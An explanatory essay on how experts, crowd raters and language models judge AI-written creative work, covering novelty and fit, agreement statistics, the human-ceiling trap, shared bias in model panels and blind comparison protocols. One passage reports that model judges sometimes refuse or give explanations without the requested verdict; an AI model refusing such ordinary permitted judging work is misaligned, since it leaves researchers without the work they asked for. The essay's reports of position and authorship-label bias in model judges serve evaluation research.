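# Experts, Crowds and Language Models as Judges of AI-Written Creative Work

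## The problem of judging creative work, and three kinds of judge

Companies and individual writers use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft slogans, campaign ideas, stories and poems. Somebody then has to decide which drafts are good, and anyone comparing how well different models write has to make the same judgment. There are three kinds of judge: practitioners of the craft, readers without training in it, and language models. Marketing is a useful starting point because a marketing text has a client and a commercial purpose as well as a reader.

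Suppose the marketing manager of Marlow, an invented brand of supermarket tea, asks a language model to propose, in under 50 words, a campaign idea that could run in any channel. The model returns two answers.

> **Four O'Clock**. Every afternoon at four, every Marlow ad goes quiet for three minutes, the time a proper cup takes to brew. Radio spots are silent, posters are blank, and a phone screen shows only steam.

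> **The Other Cup**
>
> Each box of Marlow holds one teabag in a paper sleeve marked "for someone else". The ads tell true stories of who received those teabags: a new neighbour, a night nurse, a brother nobody had rung in years.

A program can confirm that both answers keep to the word limit and name the brand, but it has no answer key for anything else. Software is easier to judge because a developer can run tests and see whether the code passes, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes as the natural method for coding tasks. For translations and summaries, researchers have long used metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that such metrics often miss meaning. They would be even worse for judging campaign ideas, because the reference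 answer would be an idea somebody had already had, and whatever most resembled it would get the top score.

So the verdict has to come from a judge, and judges can reasonably differ. One may find Four O'Clock brave, while another thinks the client is paying for three minutes of nothing. The Other Cup could strike one reader as generous and the next as mawkish. None of them has made an identifiable error. Anthropic's test of a well-made task is whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. The Marlow brief and most others worth giving to an agency probably fail this test.

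### Novelty and fit

Judges can at least say what they are looking for. Most psychologists hold that a creative product is both new and valuable. This view is so common among them that they call it the standard definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Novelty isn't enough because, as Kant observed, there can be "original nonsense". For the second condition, psychologists also use words such as "useful", "effective" and "appropriate to the task at hand". For a text that answers a brief, the plainest word is "fit", meaning that the idea suits the brand, the audience and the job.

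An advertising idea has to be both new and useful to the client. "Marlow, a lovely cup of tea for all the family" fits the brief perfectly but is worth almost nothing, because any tea brand could have run it at any time in the last century. A submarine race sponsored by Marlow that didn't feature tea would be new but of no use to a tea company. Goldenberg and Mazursky, in *Advertising Creativity*, describe creative advertising as a middle way between the banal and the bizarre.

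In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012) starts from the equation C = O × A, in which creativity is originality multiplied by adaptiveness (his word for fit). His examples are a wheel reinvented in the twenty-first century, which has zero originality, and an aeroplane made of cinderblocks, which has zero adaptiveness. Multiplying gives both a creativity of zero, whereas adding would make both look highly creative, since each has plenty of one quality.

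Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the family slogan scores 0 for originality and 1 for fit, while The Other Cup scores 0.4 and 0.8. Adding the scores puts the two ideas uncomfortably close, at 1.0 and 1.2, whereas multiplying them gives 0 and 0.32. If Four O'Clock scores 0.8 for originality and 0.4 for fit, its product is also 0.32. Two ideas can therefore get the same creativity score for quite different reasons, and a judge who prefers one of them shows which quality she weighs more heavily.

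Nobody can measure either quantity from a true zero, so the equation works better as a statement of logic than as a scoring method. It does show why the common practice of averaging ratings for novelty and fit is a mistake. On a scale of 1 to 5, a perfect cliché (1 for novelty, 5 for fit) gets the same average of 3 as an idea that is decent on both counts (3 and 3).

Simonton also proposes a third factor, surprise, which he takes from the patent office's rule that an invention must not be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Under that rule, the verdict depends on who is judging. A strategist who has seen a dozen silent adverts will not find Four O'Clock surprising, but a shopper who has never seen one may. Simonton also holds that judging usefulness takes some knowledge of the field. In *What Is Creative to Whom and Why?*, a paper on advertising agencies, Koslow, Sasser and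 Riordan (2003) argue instead that a minimally informed judge can spot originality, because she need only notice that the work is different, but that what counts as appropriate depends on the frame she brings. Both points seem right as far as they go, since a difference is easy to notice but the judge can only compare the work with things she already knows.

A more basic objection is that the definition overvalues novelty. Paul Feldwick, who worked for three decades as an advertising planner, argues in the Advertising Association's *What does creativity mean in advertising?* that advertising is a popular art that depends mostly on craft and taste. He writes that a Mozart symphony or a Pixar film is not especially original, and that people value it for other reasons. One of his examples is the 1920s headline that opens "They laughed when I sat down at the piano", which followed a known formula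 very well. The objection is strongest for finished adverts and fiction, where readers can see the execution. In a campaign idea of under 50 words, most of the craft is still to come. Even so, a rubric that leaves out craft will undervalue a good writer working in a familiar form.

### Who the judges are

A practitioner, or expert judge, is someone who does the kind of work being judged, such as a copywriter or strategist for an advert, or a trained fiction writer for a story. Researchers reach practitioners through employers, writing courses and trade bodies. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) used the newsletters of advertising associations. Practitioners remember earlier campaigns and have some sense of what a client can produce, so one might ask straight away what it costs to put a paper sleeve round a single teabag in every box.

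A lay reader is anyone without professional training in the craft. Many studies recruit lay readers through online platforms, where a researcher posts the task, sets a fee and any conditions, such as fluent English or a habit of buying tea, and accepts people who qualify. These recruits are called crowd raters. All crowd raters are lay readers, but a lay reader could also be a book club member who has read the story for pleasure. The difference matters when a result looks odd, because paid raters may have hurried, and the result may not reflect lay taste.

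The third judge is a language model prompted or specially trained to score texts or choose between them. Researchers call this LLM-as-judge, and a shorter name is "model judge". Setting one up requires writing instructions and paying for access to the model, but not recruiting anyone. People still have to check whether its verdicts are sound, and Anthropic lists calibration against human graders as a requirement for accuracy.

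### Scores and pairs

All three kinds of judge can either score a single text or compare two. Scoring usually follows a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with a scale for each. A rubric for Marlow might have one scale for fit and another for novelty, running from 1 ("any tea brand could run this") to 5 ("I have seen nothing like it"). In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts that answer the same brief and picks one. Many designs also allow a tie or a "not sure".

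A score applies to a text on its own, so the manager can learn that both of her ideas are poor. But scoring relies on judges agreeing on what a 4 means, and Anthropic warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements. Comparing two texts doesn't require a common scale, because a strict judge and a lenient one can both prefer The Other Cup. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the winner is worth running, or by how much it won. Dev and colleagues note that pairs are of limited use when no second response exists, and when the evaluator needs a finer scale to see differences in quality.

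The number of pairs also grows quickly as ideas are added. Scoring 20 ideas takes 20 scores from each judge, but comparing every idea with every other takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 choices. In practice, researchers use only some of the pairs, spread them over many judges and use statistics to work out a ranking.

Either form can come with or without criteria. A researcher may tell judges to weigh novelty and fit, or may ask which idea they would take to the client. The open question lets judges use whatever they know, including things that no rubric writer thought of, but the researcher then has to guess why they chose as they did.

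### How a model judge works

If the Marlow manager wants a model to choose between her two ideas, a short program assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompt contains an instruction ("you are judging two campaign ideas"), the criteria, the brief, the two ideas under neutral labels such as X and Y, and a rule about the format of the reply. The model generates its reply one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on its training and all the text so far. The program then extracts the verdict from the reply, stores it and moves on to the next pair.

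*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) provides template prompts for both forms of judgement. The prompt for scoring a single text requires the judge to reason step by step, then give a whole number from 1 to 10 on a separate line. The prompt for comparing two texts requires the judge to end with a verdict line containing one of three letters. A third format adds a reference answer for comparison. This suits factual questions but is little help with tea campaigns, for the same reason that the word-counting metrics failed.

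Other researchers ask for a verdict without the reasoning. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) mostly gave models the same instructions as the human annotators, and added an instruction to choose from a fixed set of options without explaining. Models sometimes refuse anyway, or give an explanation with no verdict, and in those cases Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random pick from the human annotations. Anyone who uses a model as a judge needs a rule for such replies, and readers of the results should want to know what it was.

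A language model judges a tea slogan by the same process it uses to write one, without a separate faculty of taste, and the same model can do both. The criteria in the prompt influence the verdict, but words like "original" and "memorable" are open to interpretation, so the verdict also depends on what the model learned in training. Running the same prompt again may give a different verdict.

### Four standards a judgement may be meant to match

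A judge's accuracy can only be measured against a standard, and marketing has at least four possible ones: the opinion of practitioners, the taste of the audience, the approval of the client, and what people do afterwards, which firms count in clicks or sales.

Koslow and colleagues draw on earlier accounts of agency life to argue that these differ because "fit" means different things to different people. To an account executive, who manages the agency's relations with the client, an appropriate advert is one that follows the strategy. Copywriters and art directors connect appropriateness with artistic expression. Consumers may simply want entertainment. Even "the opinion of the craft" is therefore an average over people in different jobs, and it will change with the mix of strategists and copywriters on the panel.

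Goldenberg and Mazursky observe that advertising creatives work above all for the regard of others in their profession, and that many think more highly of award juries than of research on effectiveness. Their cautionary example is Nissan's "Mr. K" campaign, which the creative community loved while dealers were left with unsold cars. They quote the motto of one worldwide agency, "It isn't creative unless it sells". Feldwick likewise thinks that nobody's judgement matters more than that of the public the agency makes the work for.

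Sales are the most objective of the four standards in that they don't depend on anybody's opinion, but they are hard to credit to an advert. Price, packaging and distribution also affect them, and Goldenberg and Mazursky concede that the Nissan case had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the campaign. Clicks are easier to attribute. In an A/B test, a firm randomly assigns people to see one of two versions of an advert and counts the responses. But some adverts, such as a silent poster with steam on it, can't be clicked. Clicks also measure immediate responses, while much advertising aims to make a brand familiar and likeable over years.

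A judge can therefore be right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose a copywriter picks Four O'Clock, as an award jury would have. Marlow's regular buyers might still prefer The Other Cup, and the manager might turn down both, one because the packing line can't add the sleeve and the other because her board won't pay for silence. The copywriter's choice would then match the jury's but not the buyers' or the manager's. So the claim that a model judge agrees with people is incomplete unless it specifies which people and what they were asked.

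The three kinds of judge also provide different evidence about these standards. A practitioner's verdict is a small sample of craft opinion, but only a forecast of sales. A crowd rater's verdict is a sample of audience taste if the raters resemble the people who buy the tea. A model judge's verdict is always a proxy because it samples none of the four standards directly, so it always needs checking against the standard it stands in for.

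Bhat and colleagues raise the usual concerns about the two substitutes for expert judgement. Crowds often lack the domain knowledge to judge originality and brand fit, while model judges can have systematic preferences and drift away from expert opinion. These concerns need different evidence. Ignorance of the trade is a defect in a rater who stands in for a strategist, but it may be exactly what the manager wants in one who stands in for a tea drinker. The individual biases of ten people will partly cancel out, but a single model that favours neat phrasing, for example, will tend to favour it in every pair, so collecting more of its verdicts only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

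## What it means for judges to agree, and how agreement is measured

Researchers measure agreement between judges in several ways, and the same judgments can show high agreement on one measure and low agreement on another. Suppose five language models, A to E, each write two campaign ideas for Marlow tea. A copywriter, a model judge and a regular tea buyer each score all ten ideas from 1 to 5 and shortlist those they give a 4 or a 5. The table shows each judge's two scores for each language model, with the average in brackets.

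| Language model | Copywriter | Model judge | Tea buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4 (4.5) | 4, 4 (4.0) | 1, 2 (1.5) |
| B | 4, 3 (3.5) | 3, 4 (3.5) | 2, 3 (2.5) |
| C | 4, 2 (3.0) | 5, 4 (4.5) | 2, 4 (3.0) |
| D | 2, 3 (2.5) | 3, 3 (3.0) | 4, 3 (3.5) |
| E | 1, 2 (1.5) | 2, 3 (2.5) | 5, 4 (4.5) |
| All ten ideas | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

### Four measures on one table

Raw percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges reach the same verdict. The copywriter and the model judge both shortlist three ideas (A's two and C's first) and both reject four (all of D's and E's), so they agree on seven of the ten ideas, or 70%.

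Some of that is luck, since even two people tossing coins would often agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The copywriter shortlists four of the ten ideas and the model judge five. If they chose independently, they would both shortlist a given idea with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and both reject it with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The copywriter and the tea buyer agree on only two ideas, and their kappa is −0.67.

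For scores, many researchers use weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The usual version squares each gap, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Between the copywriter and the model judge, the average squared gap is 1.1. Pairing their scores at random would give an average of 2.3, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.1/2.3 = 0.52.

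Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match. By average score, the copywriter ranks the language models A, B, C, D, E, and the model judge ranks them C, A, B, D, E. A and B each differ by one place, C by two, and D and E not at all, so the squared differences add up to 6. Spearman's formula for n items is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The scale runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. With only five models, a correlation of 0.70 is weak evidence of agreement, because 14 of the 120 possible orders would match the copywriter's at least this well.

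The fourth measure is the average gap between the scores. The model judge's scores are 0.5 higher on average. The average gap rises to 0.9 if we ignore the direction of each difference, because positive and negative differences no longer cancel out.

The copywriter and the tea buyer both give an average score of 3.0, but they rank the five language models in opposite orders, with a correlation of −1. Equal averages therefore don't show that one judge could replace the other. Conversely, a judge who always scored one point below the copywriter would never give the same score but would produce the same ranking.

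### When nearly everything passes

Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. Suppose two judges screen 100 ideas for anything that might embarrass the client. Each rejects six, but they have only one rejection in common. They agree on 89 acceptances and one rejection, so their raw agreement is 90%. Since each accepts 94% of the ideas, chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.8872, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11.

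Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe a case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Almost all the trials had randomised individuals. Raw agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and came to 0.88. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), in which two annotators gave most of a model's legal summaries the same rating, also treats kappa as uninformative on its own in such cases.

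Which statistic describes agreement better depends on what the judges are used for. For the two judges screening Marlow's ideas, AC1 would be 0.89, which is a fair description if the manager wants to know how often they will approve the same idea. If she is relying on them to catch the embarrassing ones, the kappa of 0.11 is more accurate, because only one of the 11 ideas that either judge rejected was rejected by both. It is probably best to publish the counts as well as the coefficient.

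An agreement percentage also depends on which items it covers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared in pairs. They found raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of this difference, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also leaves out the pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

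### Single pairs and whole rankings

A manager choosing between two ideas needs a judge who is right about that pair. If she is deciding which language model to pay for, the judge only has to rank the models correctly, which is often easier.

Suppose models A and B both answer 100 briefs, and the copywriter and the model judge each prefer A's idea on 60 of them. If the two judges' choices are unrelated, they will agree on about 52 pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). That is the chance level, so kappa is 0, even though both judges rank A above B. When two models are close, judges can also agree on most pairs but disagree about which model is better. If the copywriter picks A 52 times, and the model judge picks B on six of those pairs but otherwise makes the same choices, they agree on 94% of pairs, yet the model judge prefers B overall, 54 to 46.

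*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) provides a real example, though from ratings of chatbot behavior. On 300 single samples, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement improved substantially when the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models. Averaging works when the disagreements affect all the models equally, but not when a judge favors B's style.

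### Consistency and correctness

Agreement can also be measured between one judge's repeated scores for the same text. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested their company's system for writing branded social media posts, using 96 invented tasks for Chinese-language e-commerce. A model judge scored each text three times without being told which version of the system had produced it. Weighted kappa between the repeated scores was 0.71 for fit with the task, 0.78 for brand consistency and 0.82 for carrying out a requested revision. Two human reviewers scored the output from 24 of the tasks, and their weighted kappa was 0 for both task fit and brand consistency.

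The first set of figures compares a model with itself, and the second compares two different people, so together they don't show that the model is the better judge. There is no figure for how consistent each reviewer was, because nobody asked either of them to score the same posts twice.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain the zeros. One reviewer may have given every text the same score, which would make kappa exactly 0 whatever the other reviewer did. The reviewers' disagreements also went beyond adjacent scores such as 4 and 5, with 129 gaps of two points or more. After a third reviewer resolved the disagreements, the human scores pointed in the same direction as the model's in only one of the study's four comparisons. For example, giving the system a profile of the brand raised brand consistency by 0.16 points according to the model judge but lowered it by 0.06 according to the human reviewers.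 The human figure comes from few tasks and is compatible with a small improvement, so the study doesn't prove the model judge wrong, but the judge's steady scores aren't evidence that it is right.

A judge can be perfectly consistent without assessing quality, for example by always choosing the first of two ideas. Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this in Qwen 3 8B, a small model. It gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, but it chose one position 19 percentage points more often than an even split, even though each pair appeared in both orders. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) separates a judge's ability to ignore superficial changes to a text from its ability to notice real changes in quality, and treats both as necessary. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first ability scored only 0.319 on the second.

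Some measures of consistency provide little information about the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a model marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.52 for both the model's marks and the correct marks. The coefficient depends heavily on how much the answers vary in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only that variation. Ten competent and fairly similar tea ideas could therefore give a low coefficient even with an excellent judge.

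### The human ceiling and its trap

If two copywriters agree on only 60% of pairs, it seems unfair to expect a model judge to agree with them on 90%. Researchers therefore often compare a model judge with the human ceiling, which is how well human judges agree with one another. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated this ceiling by comparing individual raters with the combined verdict of all the raters. In most of their datasets the models stayed below it, but on ratings of recipes GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.78 against a ceiling of 0.65. A model can therefore exceed the human ceiling, but doing so may mean less than it seems to.

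*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, is the clearest recent example. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair of AI-written research reports, with five people assigned to each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs. It agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the model tracks expert consensus more closely than a typical individual expert does.

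That may be true, but it takes less skill than it sounds. Suppose that on every pair, 70% of experts prefer one report and 30% prefer the other. Two experts picked at random will agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A judge who always takes the majority side will agree with a random expert 70% of the time, 12 points above the 58% "ceiling", because each expert sometimes takes the minority side.

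The 58% is therefore a typical rate of agreement between individuals, and a judge could reach a higher one. The study's design implies that, if every expert chose one of the two reports, a judge who always sided with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of individual verdicts. The model's 68% is slightly below that range. That figure is also very uncertain because the study used only ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues give a 95% interval of 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

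This problem gets worse as people disagree more. If experts split evenly on every pair, two of them agree half the time, and a coin flip agrees with either of them just as often. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a variant of the alternative annotator test for deciding whether a model can stand in for a human rater, showed the same problem in simulations. A model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement, corrected for chance, was below 0.1, but never when it was above that level. The paper recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The two reviewers in the Aegix Pulse study agreed less than that, so by this rule their ratings could not have been used to validate any judge.

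A fairer comparison gives the person and the model the same task. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) comes close to this, using 1,600 news summaries scored by three experts. An expert's scores correlated at 0.76 on average with those of the other two, while the model judge's correlated at 0.55 with the panel's average. The expert figure is probably too high, because the experts had seen one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones.

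Human raters sometimes agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's scores for 300 model responses had an average correlation of 0.97. If a model judge's scores differ from those of a panel this consistent, disagreement among the human raters can't explain the difference.

### Agreeing with people who disagree

Five crowd raters had also scored Narayanan's news summaries. The model judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores but at only 0.04 with the crowd's. Each crowd rater's scores correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so careless clicking is not an obvious explanation for the gap. As Narayanan moved from the smallest version of the model to the largest, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed close to zero. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better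 than the model's did.

A developer could truthfully report either number as the judge's "agreement with humans". Narayanan can't say why the two groups differed, because they followed different procedures and had different backgrounds. News summaries also differ greatly from advertising. The pattern isn't universal. Bavaresco and colleagues found that models agreed better with non-experts than with experts across the datasets with graded scores that they examined.

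People in the same group can disagree too. Suppose five tea buyers give Four O'Clock, the campaign that goes silent every afternoon, a score of 5, and five others give it a 1. A model judge that scores it 3 matches their average but doesn't match any buyer's score. A manager who sees only the 3 would miss what she most needs to know, which is that half her customers love the idea and half can't stand it.

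Researchers can report agreement separately for easy and contested items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. The model judge matched the most common label more often when more of the people agreed. An overall agreement figure therefore depends partly on how many obvious cases the test contains, and a researcher could raise it by adding tea ideas so bad that everyone rejects them.

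Another option is to decide in advance whose view the model should reproduce. *AltRA-Test* also simulated raters split into a larger and a smaller camp. A model that followed the larger camp usually passed, while one that followed the smaller camp rarely passed when the larger camp dominated. This is fine for a mass-market tea, but if Marlow is launching a smoky loose-leaf blend for a few enthusiasts, the smaller camp may be the only people who would buy it.

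### What averaging repairs

When people disagree because each is a little erratic, the remedy is to average more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be. If r is the correlation between two individual raters' scores, the reliability of a panel of k raters is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose two copywriters' scores for the same tea ideas correlate at 0.30. A panel of five would have a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68. Ten copywriters would reach 3 / 3.7 = 0.81 and twenty would reach 0.90, so the second ten add much less than the first.

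The formula splits each score into a part that all raters share and a part specific to one rater. The shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variation, and the individual part for 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variation in the individual part by k. The shared part then accounts for r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variation in the average, which rearranges into the formula above. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable, so *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which applies it to five model judges from different providers, treats the result as approximate.

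The calculation doesn't distinguish good judgement from shared taste. If all ten copywriters trained at agencies that prized silence and white space, they may all overrate Four O'Clock, and the formula counts that preference towards the panel's reliability. Narayanan's crowd raters had an individual reliability of 0.49 when judging the coherence of a summary, which the formula raises to 0.83 for the average of five raters. The expert panel's figure was 0.79. Both panels were reliable by the usual standards, but their average scores were almost uncorrelated.

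In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) uses a mathematical model to calculate how shared bias affects a panel. If the biases of twelve similarly trained evaluators correlate at 0.9, the panel reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Its random noise still falls to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel looks much more certain than any single member even though it is almost as biased.

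This weakness is pronounced in panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder overlap for judgements of which answer is better, with ten model judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Neither study used creative writing, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Either way, to find out whether ten model judges share a bias, the manager would learn more by showing the same ideas to some people who buy the tea than by adding an eleventh similar model.

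## Blinding and anonymised comparison

A whole panel can also share a prejudice about who wrote a text. The usual remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the judges who or what wrote each text. Judges can still guess, however, and things other than authorship can sway their votes.

### What a label does to a verdict

The simplest test is to show people the same text under different labels. Raj, Berg and Seamans did this with creative writing by ChatGPT in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Across 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Participants also regarded the work as less authentic. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human and the writing as a collaboration, but nothing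 they tried reliably reduced the penalty.

A difference in ratings between texts labelled as AI-written and human-written could reflect a penalty for AI or a bonus for people. To tell which, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't know how the texts were written. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) reports an early study of advertising text that included such a group. Ten professional content creators and GPT-4 each wrote short adverts for products such as an air fryer, and campaign messages on subjects such as recycling. Among the 1,203 online participants, those who didn't know how the texts were written were more satisfied with GPT-4's than with the professionals' (5.29 against 4.93 on a seven-point scale). Knowing that a professional had written a text raised satisfaction by 0.09 points and the price participants would pay by about 20%. Knowing that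 GPT-4 had written it made no clear difference. Models and public attitudes have changed since 2023, so the study is better evidence that labels matter than of who writes better adverts now.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) also tested false labels. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's passage.

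| Authors shown | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People's choices moved by 13.7 percentage points between true and swapped labels, and the models' choices moved by 34.3. The models' bias was about as large when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. Leaving an author's name in a model judge's prompt could therefore bias judgments more than leaving one on a questionnaire for people.

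However, hiding the author is not always right. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes experiments in which AI-made visual adverts drew up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts, but telling consumers that AI was involved reduced clicks by 31.5%. If Marlow's adverts have to carry an AI label, a blind test will show which idea people prefer without the label, but the manager also needs to know how people respond to the labelled adverts.

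### Judges who guess

Readers in an experiment on Czech poetry formed beliefs about who had written the stanzas even without labels. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut existing poems at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 to write another stanza. They paired each AI stanza with the one the poet had actually written next, making 16 pairs. The 126 native speakers in the analysis each read 16 of the 32 stanzas, never both from the same pair. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each stanza, then rated it on several five-point scales.

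Their guesses were right 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and confident guesses were no more accurate than hesitant ones. The average ratings for liking, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 4, depend on how we sort the stanzas:

| | By a person | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual author | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Author the reader believed in | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Readers also thought the AI stanzas were at least as imaginative as the poets' and made more sense, but they gave lower ratings on both scales to stanzas they believed were by AI.

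Suspicion of AI may have lowered the ratings, or readers may have disliked a stanza first and then inferred that a machine wrote it. The second possibility would help explain why they guessed worse than chance, since they preferred the AI stanzas and would have credited what they liked to people. Marklová and colleagues say their data can't show which caused which, and *Beauty Is Human* (2026) leaves the same question open for images. Haverals and Martin assigned the labels themselves, so their experiment does show that belief about authorship can change a verdict. Both may have happened in the Czech study.

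The order of the questions may also matter. The Czech readers had to think about AI before rating each stanza, whereas the blind group in the Queneau study never saw AI mentioned. A researcher who wants to know what judges suspected can ask them at the end.

### Expectations about a particular model

Judges can also have opinions about particular language models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 online participants each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. A landing page described the model accurately to a third of them, as a stronger model to another third, and as a weaker one to the rest. All of them used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms.

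Before starting, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. Participants produced better work with a stronger model, but how the model was described had no clear effect on quality. The quality of their work also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions rose when the model met or exceeded expectations and when participants became more confident in working with it.

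Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, partly measure expectations. Their evidence doesn't establish this for anonymous votes, because their participants believed they knew which chatbot they were rating, while voters on a blind leaderboard compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The study is a good reason to hide names, but it doesn't show how much bias remains once they are hidden.

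The result on quality depends on GPT-5's scores for the finished work. As a check, three people scored 54 submissions from each task without knowing which model or description the participant had received. GPT-5's scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.301 across the three tasks, and two individual raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.298. Morabito and colleagues treat these figures as similar, but the comparison falls into the human-ceiling trap again, because the average of three people's scores is easier to match than one person's.

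If two raters' scores correlate at r, an equally good rater's scores should correlate with the average of three other raters' scores at about r × √(3 / (1 + 2r)), by the reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula. The last column below gives this estimate for each task.

| Task | Two raters | GPT-5 and the raters' average | Expected for another rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
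| Job message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

GPT-5 probably did better on the pictures than another person would have, but worse on both writing tasks. The samples are small, so these figures are rough, but a judge this noisy could easily miss a small effect of the description on writing quality.

### A blind protocol, step by step

If the Marlow manager wants to compare several language models, with a panel of copywriters and a language model as judges, she can borrow most of her procedure from Bhat and colleagues, whose judges were advertising practitioners.

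She first removes the models' names and any greeting or sign-off that might identify them. She also prints every idea in the same layout, because a judge might prefer one layout without noticing. When her model proposed its two ideas, it ran the title of Four O'Clock into the text but put The Other Cup on its own line.

Next she assigns the pairs, spreading the briefs and models evenly across the copywriters so that no brief's result depends on one person's taste. The ideas in each pair are labelled X and Y, in an order a program picks at random.

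Each copywriter can choose X, choose Y, say that they are too similar, or say that she isn't sure. The manager needs to record the last two answers separately, because only "too similar", which counts as a draw, is a judgement about the ideas. The manager also has to decide in advance how to count draws. If A wins 30 comparisons, B wins 20 and 50 are draws, leaving out the draws gives A a win rate of 60%, while counting each as half a win gives 55%. The public comparison site described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) counts a draw as half a win and offers two kinds, "both good" and "both bad". That distinction would help a manager who may not want to run either idea.

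Bhat and colleagues revealed the models' names only after each vote, and showed participants a provisional personal ranking after 15 evaluations to encourage them to continue. This makes the task more interesting, but participants who see the names after every vote may begin to recognise a model's style, so it is safer to reveal them at the end of the session.

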